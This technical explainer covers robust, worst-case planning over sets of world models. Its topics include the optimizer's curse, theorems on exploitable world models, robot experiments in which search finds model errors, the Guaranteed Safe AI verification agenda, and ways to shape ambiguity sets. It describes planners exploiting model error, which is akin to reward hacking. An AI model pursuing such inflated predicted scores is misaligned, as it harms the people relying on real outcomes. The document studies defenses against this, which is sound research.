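# Worst-case planning over sets of world models as a defense against exploiting model error

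## Planning with a world model and the idea of a worst case

Worst-case planning is a way of choosing actions when the planner's model of the world may be wrong. A planner here is a program that predicts the result of each available course of action and picks the one with the best predicted result. It makes these predictions with a world model, a mathematical or learned description of what follows from each action. No world model is exact, and a planner that searches hard for the highest score tends to find a course of action that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Worst-case planning uses a set of models, scores each course of action by its lowest result across the set, and picks the one whose lowest result is highest. The mathematics of this rule, under the name of robust Markov decision processes, has been an active research field since the mid-2000s, and a recent proposal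 for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees includes the same idea.

### A courier and two roads

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a decision problem made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of introductory notes, contains an example small enough to solve by hand. The version here replaces its abstract states with a courier who starts at a depot and takes either the north road or the south road to a customer. On each trip exactly one road is open, the north road with probability p and the south road with probability 1 − p. The courier earns a reward of 1 for reaching the customer and nothing for running into a barrier. Either way, the courier is back at the depot one period later and chooses again, and this repeats forever.

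That makes three states (depot, delivery, barrier) and two actions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each period of delay, which keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite. The world model consists of a single number, the assumed value of p.

A policy is a rule that selects an action given the current state or the history so far. "Always north" is a policy. So is "toss a coin each time", and so is "north until it fails, then south". The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards it earns under a given model. For a courier who takes the north road with probability x on every trip, Grand-Clément derives

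value = γ / (1 − γ²) × [xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through on one trip, and the fraction is the total a courier would collect by getting through every time. With γ = 0.9, the fraction is about 4.74, so if p is 0.6, "always north" is worth 2.84 and "always south" is worth 1.89.

Real problems have too many states for a formula like this, and the world model is often a neural network trained on recorded experience. A planner can search at decision time by simulating many candidate action sequences from the current state, scoring them and carrying out the start of the best one. It usually plans again after observing the result. PlaNet and TD-MPC2 work this way. Another approach is to train a policy inside the model. In Dreamer, the example given in *Second Thoughts* (2026), a network practises on imagined experience until it can act quickly without search.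 Hybrids use a learned policy to guide the search. *World Models* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes optimizing at decision time from doing that work during training. The choice affects speed and the amount of computation, but both approaches are vulnerable to model error because both optimize a predicted score. Search encounters errors near the current state, and training can build errors into the policy.

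### Model exploitation

Suppose the courier's firm has estimated p at 0.6 from a few weeks of records, but the true figure is 0.4. The planner picks "always north" because the model predicts it will earn 2.84, but it earns 1.89. "Always south", which the model rated lower, would have earned 2.84. This is model exploitation, which means choosing a policy because the model overrates it, so that it does worse in reality than an alternative.

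*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts a closely related idea in symbols. Write J(π) for the value of policy π under one transition model and J′(π) for its value under another. The two models are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π). The definition concerns rankings only, so a reversal that costs a fraction of a point counts as much as a ruinous one. (The paper goes on to prove that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large.)

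A planner can exploit model error just by maximizing predicted return. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes a case from Boney and colleagues in which successive rounds of planning lowered the true return while the predicted return stayed high.

### The max-min rule

Worst-case planning replaces the single model with an ambiguity set, 𝒰: the set of models over which the planner takes the worst case. Writing V(π, P) for the value of policy π under model P, the rule is to find

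max over π of [ min over P in 𝒰 of V(π, P) ].

Grand-Clément explains that worst-case planning is usually pictured as a game. The planner commits to a policy, and then an imaginary adversary, traditionally called Nature, picks the model in the set that gives that policy its lowest value. In the basic version, Nature chooses once and the model then stays fixed.

Two actions and three models are enough to show how the rule parts company with averaging.

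| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Action B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 |

A planner that weights the models equally takes A, and would keep taking A until the probability of Model 3 rose above 3/7, or about 43%. The max-min planner takes B as long as Model 3 is in the set, whether the chance that Model 3 is true is 40% or one in a million. B scores 8 points more than A if Model 3 is true and 6 points less if it is false. Whether B is a sensible choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether Model 3 was plausible enough to include, which is why so much of the research on robust planning concerns how to build the set.

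A policy can do well under the worst-case rule by learning which model is true. In the courier example, suppose the set holds just two models, p = 0 and p = 1, so that one road is always open and the other always closed, but the courier doesn't know which. "Always north" and "always south" both have a worst case of zero. Tossing a coin before each trip yields 2.37 under either model. A better policy tosses a coin for the first trip only, sees whether that road is open, and from then on takes the road that must be open. Its worst case is 4.29, close to the 4.74 that perfect knowledge would bring. This example favors learning, because the courier misses at most one delivery while finding out which road is open. Where a failed test does lasting damage, learning by trial may not be worth the risk.

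### The basic guarantee

The appeal of the rule rests on one inequality. Let P* be the true model, and suppose it is in the set. Then for every policy π,

V(π, P*) ≥ min over P in 𝒰 of V(π, P),

because V(π, P*) is one of the numbers over which the minimum runs, and a minimum is never larger than any of those numbers. That is the whole proof.

If the set of models contains the true one, a policy's worst-case score can be too low but never too high. This holds for every policy at once, so it holds for whichever policy the search selects, however long the search runs. A score from a single model has no such guarantee. Among a million candidate plans, the top scorer is disproportionately likely to be one whose score is too high, and a wider search makes this worse.

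The inequality guarantees that the max-min planner earns at least the worst case it computed, but the policy it chooses may not be the best one available. If Model 1 in the table is true, the planner earns 4 when it could have earned 10, and it still has the two actions in the wrong order in the ranking sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

The floor is reliable only if the true model is in the set (a later section deals with the case where it is not), the rewards measure what people care about, and the algorithm finds the minimum over the set. Finding that minimum can be hard. Grand-Clément proves that for a general convex set of models, it may be NP-hard merely to decide whether the worst-case value of one fixed policy falls below a given number. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. If a shortcut stops at a fairly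 bad model when the set contains a worse one, the floor it gives is too high, and the real result can fall below it.

Researchers build the set in a few different ways. One is to include every model within some radius of a single estimate; Grand-Clément suggests letting each transition probability vary by a small ε, adjusted to the number of times that transition appears in the data. In the courier example, changing the radius can change the max-min choice even when the data stay the same. With an estimate of 0.6 and a radius of 0.05, p lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and "always north" is the max-min choice with a floor of 2.61. With a radius of 0.2, p could be as low as 0.4, which lowers the floor of "always north" to 1.89. The best policy among those that ignore history is then the coin toss, with a floor of 2.37.

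A Bayesian planner starts with many hypotheses about the world, updates their probabilities on the evidence, and takes the worst case over those that remain plausible. The set of models can also be a list, such as several neural networks trained separately or one simulator run under many settings. The worst case over a short list is easy to compute, but the list protects against an error only if at least one model in it does not make that error.

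### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern about model error in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes making AI systems safe by proof. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss failures and because conditions will drift away from those in which they tested the system. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

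Even a correct proof that a policy is safe in a world model doesn't establish that it is safe in the world if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if there is reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone has to estimate ε, because it comes with no proof.

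Dalrymple and colleagues respond by putting the uncertainty inside the model. In their formal definition, a world model may return a set of probability distributions (a credal set) for each state and action. It must also cover every future effect that bears on the specification, overestimating the range of possibilities where feasible. This comes close to requiring the ambiguity set to contain the truth. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and making the verifier check the specification against every one, which is a worst case over a set. At the far end of their scale of approaches, there is no world model, and the specification has to hold in all possible worlds. They mention that sensors might meet that standard but social phenomena will not.

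One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. They also reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker, because verifiers can't use and experts can't audit a model that exists only in the AI's weights.

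As of late 2026, the proposal remains a research agenda. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, finds no approach that is sound, complete and scalable, ties formal terms firmly to their real meaning, and keeps the agent useful. Only runtime monitoring has reached production, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead.

The largest effort tied to the agenda is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led at first. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's £18 million machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded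 AI pivot* (2025) that general frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon supply many of the needed abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and the programme has abandoned a planned second round of funding for physical applications. The new director, Ammann, adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

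ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme runs until the end of 2027. It still funds theory, including languages for world models that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which can't be assigned a probability. Its applied work now starts with cybersecurity. The funding page invites teams to build critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs under stated threat models, with a separate team attacking each result. Ammann still lists energy grids and medical devices as later applications. Software is an easier place to start because much of the world model can be a list of permitted inputs and attacker capabilities.

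## How search finds the errors in a model

A world model can mislead a planner even if it overestimates as often as it underestimates, because the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) worked out the consequences for decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the top one. Their argument applies directly to a program that scores plans.

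### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three actions are all worth zero, and the planner has an estimate of each action's value. Each estimate has an independent random error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner takes the action with the highest estimate. Since the actions are worth the same, this is the action with the largest error, which is probably positive and is 0.85 on average. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so the overestimate comes entirely from picking the highest.

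With more actions to pick from, the winner's error grows:

| Equally good actions | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The growth is slow because huge errors almost never occur in a normal distribution. If the model instead gives one plan in a thousand a score that is far too high, a search over 10 random plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan, and a search over 10,000 is nearly certain to include one.

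Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither normal errors nor equally good actions. Write S for an action's estimated value and v for its true value. Let c be the action the planner chooses and b the action that is truly best. Then

S(c) − v(c) ≥ S(c) − v(b) ≥ S(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The true values alone determine which action is b, so its estimate is right on average and the last term averages zero. The first term, the planner's disappointment, therefore averages at least zero.

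The overestimate is largest when the actions are equally good. If three actions are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and the planner finds the best action 73% of the time. (The 2006 paper gave the overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) The overestimate is also smaller when the actions share errors. Suppose two equally good actions each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the planner picks it. If the errors are always identical, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero.

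### Why the safety margin has to vary

An inflated score does harm only when it lifts a worse action above a better one. If all the actions are equally good, the chosen action returns less than predicted, but no other choice would have done better. Harmful misranking happens most easily when the model's predictions are much less accurate for some actions than for others.

Suppose a planner has 90 familiar actions, each worth 1, which the model scores with a standard error of 0.1. It also has 10 unfamiliar actions, each worth 0, which the model scores with a standard error of 1. The best score among the familiar actions will be about 1.25, while the best among the unfamiliar ones averages 1.54. The planner picks a worthless action about two times in three, even though 90% of its options are good and scored accurately.

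If the planner subtracts twice each action's own standard error from its score, the familiar actions lose 0.2, the unfamiliar ones lose 2, and the planner now takes a worthless action only about 1% of the time. Subtracting 2 from all 100 scores doesn't help, because the scores stay in the same order and the planner takes the same action as before. So a defense against model error helps only if it lowers scores more where the error is larger, and it makes the choice worse if it lowers them more in the wrong places.

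This applies to worst-case planning too, because a policy's worst-case score is its score under the central estimate minus a margin, which is the drop in score from that estimate to the worst model in the set. For the courier with an estimated p of 0.6, a radius of 0.05 lowers the scores of "always north" and "always south" by 0.24 each, and a radius of 0.2 lowers them by 0.95 each, so no radius puts south ahead of north. The set can change the decision only from north to the coin toss, which has a margin of zero because it earns the same whatever p is.

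Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian and involves no worst case. The analyst starts from a prior belief about what options of this kind are worth and pulls each estimate toward it, further if the estimate is noisy. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6 and now ranks higher. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, they shrink in proportion, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking or the decision. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probability distributions. Worst-case planning has much the same problem, since whoever builds the set has to know roughly where the model is inaccurate.

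### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

The optimizer's curse treats errors as random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines what must be true of any wrong model, using the definition in which two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its main theorem is that two transition models are exploitable if they are non-trivial and non-equivalent and the set of policies contains an open subset. Non-trivial means that neither model gives every policy the same value, and non-equivalent means that the two models don't rank all policies identically. An open subset is, roughly, some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small changes in its action probabilities.

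This can look circular, since models that rank policies differently must disagree about something. But they could have disagreed only over ties. One can imagine a simplified world model that fails to tell some policies apart and never puts two in the wrong order, and such a model would be safe to plan with. The theorem rules it out. (For reward functions, where the same kind of reversal defines reward hacking, safe simplifications do exist for almost any finite list of policies. The paper finds no matching guarantee for transition models.)

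The proof uses the fact that a policy's value changes smoothly as its action probabilities change. At each policy, each of the two models has a direction in which value rises fastest. If these directions differ anywhere in the open subset, some small step raises value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after the step form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the subset, the paper shows that the two models must rank all policies identically, which contradicts the assumption.

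The step can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem implies nothing about large losses, and the planner may have no reason to choose either policy in the reversed pair. Reversals also occur among policies within 0.01 of the true optimum, where choosing the worse policy loses at most 0.01.

To deal with size, the paper introduces a tolerance ε and ignores a reversal unless the gap between the two policies exceeds ε under both models. It measures model error by δ, the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. (Total variation distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) It measures how far ahead the planner looks by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

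H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

With a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore lets the planner look about nine times as far ahead.

The formula comes from a bound on how far a policy's value can move between the models. At effective horizon h, that is at most

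B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Two policies can swap places by more than ε each way only if their movements add up to more than 2ε, which requires B to exceed ε. At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 10 = 1, which equals the tolerance.

No better bound is possible in general. The paper's example is a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, where one action is safe and the other leads, with probability δ, to a state that gives no reward forever. The two models disagree about which action is safe. In most problems, the reversal is smaller than in this worst case. When the courier's model has p at 0.6 and the truth is 0.4, δ is 0.2 and the effective horizon is 10, so the bound allows a reversal of 6.4 points, but the actual reversal is 0.95.

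A more serious limitation for learned models is that δ must be the maximum error over all states and actions rather than the average. If a model is perfect except for one action in one state, where it predicts with certainty something that never happens, then δ is 1, and the guaranteed horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps.

### Exploitation in learned models

Robotics researchers knew in the 1990s that controllers tuned in simulation could fail on real machines. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, "model exploitation" became a standard term only after Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper on recurrent world models and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. Experiments from 2026 measure the effect closely.

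In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. Its planner starts from random action sequences and adjusts them in up to 90 small steps, each meant to bring the predicted end point closer to a goal. At 720 saved moments, the researchers ran the plans in the simulator to see where the robot actually ended up. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after ten steps of search and to 22.8 after 30, but rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between predicted and real error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

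They then tested whether the model could at least rank plans, giving it eight at a time from the same starting point. When the plans were action sequences from the training data, it picked the best one 27% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. When each plan came from a separate long search, it picked the best one 12% of the time. Search had already selected these plans for errors that raised their scores, so the scores no longer indicated which plan was better. The model's weights were the same in both tests, which is strong evidence that search causes the failure.

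*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) introduces RP1, a planner for a simulated robot arm that must pick up a cube and set it down at a target. RP1 is a small neural network that improves a plan in eight rounds, and it learns to do this by practising against a fixed world model. It needs 9 simulated runs per decision, where a standard sampling planner uses 9,000, and it succeeds more often. When Sommer and Schilling looked at its failures, they found that the gripper had missed the cube, but the world model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search would not help, because the missed grasp succeeds in the model.

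### Remedies without a worst case

Planning over a shorter horizon leaves less time for errors to build up, but it also makes the planner shortsighted. At an effective horizon of 11, a harm 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size, so a planner can be safe from model exploitation and still fail to avoid a slow disaster. Practical planners usually simulate a few steps and then add a learned estimate of all later reward, but that estimate can also be too high. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses this approach and looks three steps ahead. It takes five plans from a trained policy and improves each one once, which requires 15 evaluations of the world model per decision instead of the usual planner's 9,216. It also subtracts a penalty where several value estimates disagree, a method discussed in a later section.

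A second remedy is to keep the search close to behaviour that the training data cover, for example by starting from a policy's own suggestions. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on recorded trajectories to propose plans that head for the goal, and used the world model mainly to choose among them. The robot's success rate in the maze rose from 67.6% to 78.7%. Adding five steps of search, with a penalty for straying from the proposal, raised it to 89.1% with about one twenty-sixth of the original computation. More search didn't help. In a test on one of the models, two steps gave 94.7% and twenty gave 90.7%.

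Staying near the data is not enough if the data contain nothing useful. In the ranking test, the model judged recorded action sequences most accurately, but the ones it picked ended up furthest from the goal because nobody had recorded them with that goal in mind.

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that watches a robot policy and, when progress stalls, hands control to a planner for a few actions. The planner begins with the action the policy proposed and varies it only in directions common in the recorded data. Replacing those directions with generic smooth noise lowered success on four simulated tasks from 80.9% to 76.2%. Over ten tasks and 3,000 trials, the full system raised success from 72.6% to 81.5%. It rescued 369 attempts that would have failed and ruined 102 that would have succeeded. It did worse than the policy alone on one task, where the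 world model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle when the gripper had not caught it, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

On the task of opening a lunchbox with a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 40% to 60%. The planner had intervened at least once in all 20 failed trials, so the system had detected the problem each time but failed to fix it.

A third approach is to correct the model where the planner has exposed errors. Sommer and Schilling ran RP1 in the simulator and collected 3,600 episodes per round, including the missed grasps. They mixed these in equal parts with the original data, trained the world model further, and retrained RP1 on the corrected model. They did this for two world models, LeWM and PLDM. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the benchmark's episodes, so they also report an adjusted score, on which doing nothing scores 0 and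 succeeding in every episode scores 100.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

Failures fell by about a third with LeWM and by more than half with PLDM. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds of retraining and kept whichever did better on separate validation tasks. They kept the first for LeWM because the second added nothing, while PLDM needed both. They report far fewer imagined grasps with LeWM, but not zero, and they can't predict when exploitation will return. This is to be expected, because the retrained planner searches the corrected model just as hard, and the new data cover only the errors that the old planner found.

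Retraining on failures also requires the failures to happen first. That is harmless with a simulated cube, but unacceptable if the first failure could be a catastrophe. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to avoid this by having people compare pairs of imagined trajectories. The choice of question matters a great deal. Someone asked which of two routes through a maze is better may choose the shorter one even though it goes through a wall, which reinforces the model's error, but will reject that route if asked which is more realistic.

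RENEW concentrates its questions where the model is most uncertain. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correct predictions in a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while spreading the questions evenly raised it to 93.2%. In these experiments, a program that knew the true maze answered the questions, so human judges would probably do somewhat worse. The method also can find only errors that look absurd to a person, such as walking through a wall, so it would miss slight errors about friction or drug doses.

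## Choosing the shape and size of the ambiguity set

The worst case a planner computes depends on which models are in the set. When data are available, the usual approach is to estimate a probability distribution and include every distribution close to it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the decision with the best worst-case expected result over such a set. The designer must choose how to measure closeness, which determines the set's shape, and how far the set extends from the estimate, which determines its size.

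Write P̂ for the estimate, d for a measure of distance between distributions and r for the radius. If action a earns a reward R(a, z) that depends on an uncertain outcome z, DRO solves

max over a of [ min over P with d(P, P̂) ≤ r of E_P[R(a, z)] ].

The set in the inner problem is a ball around P̂. When its radius is zero, it contains only P̂, and the formula reduces to ordinary planning. In an MDP, the planner estimates a separate next-state distribution for each state-action pair, so it needs a ball for each pair. Most methods assume rectangularity, which means Nature can pick the worst distribution in each ball independently.

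Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by these two values keeps implausible members however much data arrives. A ball around an estimated distribution can shrink as data accumulate. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of robust MDPs, call such balls discrepancy-based sets.

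### How far Nature can move the probabilities

The simplest distance is total variation, the largest gap in the probability of any one event. Suppose the estimate gives a plan a 95% chance of a reward of 1 and a 5% chance of nothing. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, Nature can move 0.1 of probability from the good outcome to the bad one, and the worst-case expected reward is 0.85. (Many papers use the L1 distance instead, which adds up the absolute differences between the individual probabilities. It is exactly twice the total variation, so this ball has an L1 radius of 0.2.)

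The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from P̂ is the sum over outcomes of P(z) log(P(z)/P̂(z)). A KL radius of 0.07 also gives a worst case of 0.85 in this example, but the KL ball limits rare outcomes much more tightly than the total-variation ball. If the estimate gives a disaster a probability of 0.1%, Nature can raise it to 10.1% within the total-variation ball but only to about 2.9% within the KL ball.

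Finding the worst distribution in a KL ball looks like a search over all the probabilities at once. The general dual formula in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues reduces it to a search over one number:

worst case = max over λ > 0 of [ −λ log E_P̂[exp(−R/λ)] − λr ].

Here λ is the penalty on Nature per unit of divergence. Multiplying each estimated probability by exp(−R/λ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the worst distribution, which shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. In the example, the best λ is about 0.83. The good outcome's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.283, while the bad outcome's stays at 0.05. Dividing 0.283 by the total of 0.333 gives the good outcome a probability of 0.85 again.

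That multiplication also causes the main weakness of the KL ball. If the estimate gives an outcome zero probability, multiplying leaves it at zero, so every distribution in the ball rules that outcome out, whatever the radius. (In the definition, the ratio P(z)/P̂(z) would otherwise be infinite.) An estimate made from observed frequencies gives zero probability to every disaster that hasn't happened yet. An event with a true probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. A common repair is to give every listed outcome a small starting probability, but this doesn't help with disasters that nobody thought to list.

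The problem is worse when outcomes are continuous, such as positions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a KL ball around the raw samples contains the true distribution with probability zero. This is because every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the exact positions in the data, which have probability zero under the true distribution.

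### Moving outcomes as well as probabilities

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart outcomes are. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The ball can therefore include unobserved outcomes, provided they lie near observed ones.

Suppose a robot has always driven past a ledge at a distance of 5 cm and has never fallen. A Wasserstein radius of 1 cm allows up to a 20% chance of a fall, because moving 20% of the probability by 5 cm gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 cm. If the robot has always kept 50 cm away, the same radius allows at most a 2% chance.

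| Ambiguity set | Worst-case chance of a fall, path 5 cm from the ledge | Path 50 cm from the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| KL, any radius | 0% | 0% |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Wasserstein, radius 1 cm | 20% | 2% |

Only the Wasserstein ball gives the planner a reason to steer away from the ledge, because its designer chose to measure distance in centimetres. That choice suits a robot whose position is slightly uncertain. It suits a car whose brakes might fail less well, because a brake failure isn't a small displacement of normal driving.

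This worst case has a dual too. Rewritten for rewards, the version in Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, is

worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ E_P̂[ min over z′ of (R(z′) + λ‖z′ − z‖) ] − λr ].

For each recorded outcome z, the worst-case calculation finds the outcome z′ with the lowest reward after adding a penalty of λ per centimetre between z and z′. If a fall reduces the reward by 1 point and the ledge is 5 cm away, the best λ is 0.2 and the worst-case expected reward is −0.2, matching the 20% in the table. When the reward changes by at most L points per centimetre, the worst model in the ball lowers the expected reward by at most rL. No such L exists at a ledge, where moving a millimetre can turn a safe outcome into a fall.

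Whichever distance is used, setting the same radius for every action can put the safety margin in the wrong place. When P̂ is a normal distribution and the reward is linear in the outcome, the worst-case expected reward over a KL ball of radius r is exactly the mean minus √(2r) standard deviations, so a radius of 2 subtracts two standard deviations. But these measure the spread of the model's predicted outcomes, which may have little to do with how wrong the model is. The planner therefore applies a wide margin to a gamble with well-known odds and a narrow one to a confident prediction based on very little data. To correct this, the radius has to be larger where data are scarce.

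### A radius from the number of samples

A standard bound ties the radius to the number of observations. For an MDP with S states and A actions, and n recorded transitions from each state-action pair, Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the L1 radius

ψ = √( (2/n) × log(S × A × 2^S / δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every true next-state distribution lies within ψ of its observed frequencies.

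To derive the formula, suppose the L1 distance exceeds ψ. Then the observed frequency of some event (a subset of next states) must be off by more than ψ/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this for one event to exp(−nψ²/2). There are S × A state-action pairs and 2^S events for each, so the chance that the L1 distance exceeds ψ for at least one pair is at most S × A × 2^S × exp(−nψ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ψ gives the formula.

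With 10 states, 4 actions, 95% confidence and 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the radius is about 0.165. Halving it takes 4,000 samples per pair, because the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the radius only to 0.187.

Adding states greatly increases the amount of data needed. With 100 states, the radius at 1,000 samples per pair is 0.40, and bringing it back to 0.165 takes about 5,750 samples per pair. There are also ten times as many pairs, so the data set has to grow from 40,000 transitions to about 2.3 million.

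Even the smaller radius makes planning quite cautious. An L1 radius of 0.165 lets Nature move about 0.08 of probability from the best next state to the worst. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the values of two states can differ by as much as 10, so the worst case can subtract up to 0.74 at each step, where the reward is at most 1.

### Wasserstein balls in high dimension

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn similarly derive a radius at which a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with a given confidence. If each outcome is described by m numbers, with m above 2, and extreme values are rare enough under the true distribution, this radius shrinks like N^(−1/m) as the number of samples N grows. When m is 10, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

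The rate is slow because samples leave large gaps in high dimensions. If N samples are spread evenly through an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each represents a cell of volume 1/N, whose side is N^(−1/m). In ten dimensions, that side is 0.5 with 1,000 samples and still 0.25 with a million. The gaps between samples are about that size, and any ball that includes the true distribution needs a radius large enough to span them. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a better analysis cannot improve the rate by much.

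A planner can often use a ball too small to contain the true distribution. The worst-case score is still no higher than the real one as long as the ball contains some distribution at least as bad for the chosen plan as the true one. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's simulated investment decisions with ten assets, the radii that worked best shrank roughly like N^(−1/2), far faster than the N^(−1/10) of their own guarantee. Widening the ball improved real performance up to a point and then made it worse. At very large radii, the investor splits the money equally among the assets regardless of the data.

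In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) look for the smallest radius at which, with a chosen confidence, the ball contains at least one distribution that would make the truly best decision optimal. That distribution doesn't have to be the true one. For any fixed number of dimensions, the resulting radius shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. However, their general argument holds only as the sample size tends to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee the chosen confidence with, for example, 200 records.

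Gao showed that for finite samples, a radius of order 1/√n (ignoring logarithms) is enough to ensure that, with high probability, the true expected loss of every decision is at most its worst-case loss plus a remainder of order 1/n. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension because the average of a single quantity over n samples is off by about 1/√n, however many numbers describe each sample. The ball only has to raise each decision's estimated loss by that much. In ten dimensions, halving the radius therefore takes four times as much data instead of 1,024 times.

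Like the basic guarantee, the result covers every decision at once, so it holds for whichever one a search picks. But Gao's conditions limit how sharply the loss can change between nearby outcomes. Smooth losses such as fuel use or delay can meet these conditions, but the ledge doesn't, and many of the harms that a safety planner worries about are more like the ledge.

### Bayesian sets

The L1 bound holds for any transition probabilities, which is one reason it is so wide. Petrik and Russell instead start from a prior and draw possible transition probabilities from the posterior, with 1,000 draws per state-action pair in their experiments. They measure each draw's distance from the posterior mean and set the radius so that all but a fraction δ/(S × A) of the draws fall inside, which gives a Bayesian credible region. This region was much tighter than the L1 bound when the prior was informative,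 but only slightly tighter in a test problem where the prior was nearly uninformative.

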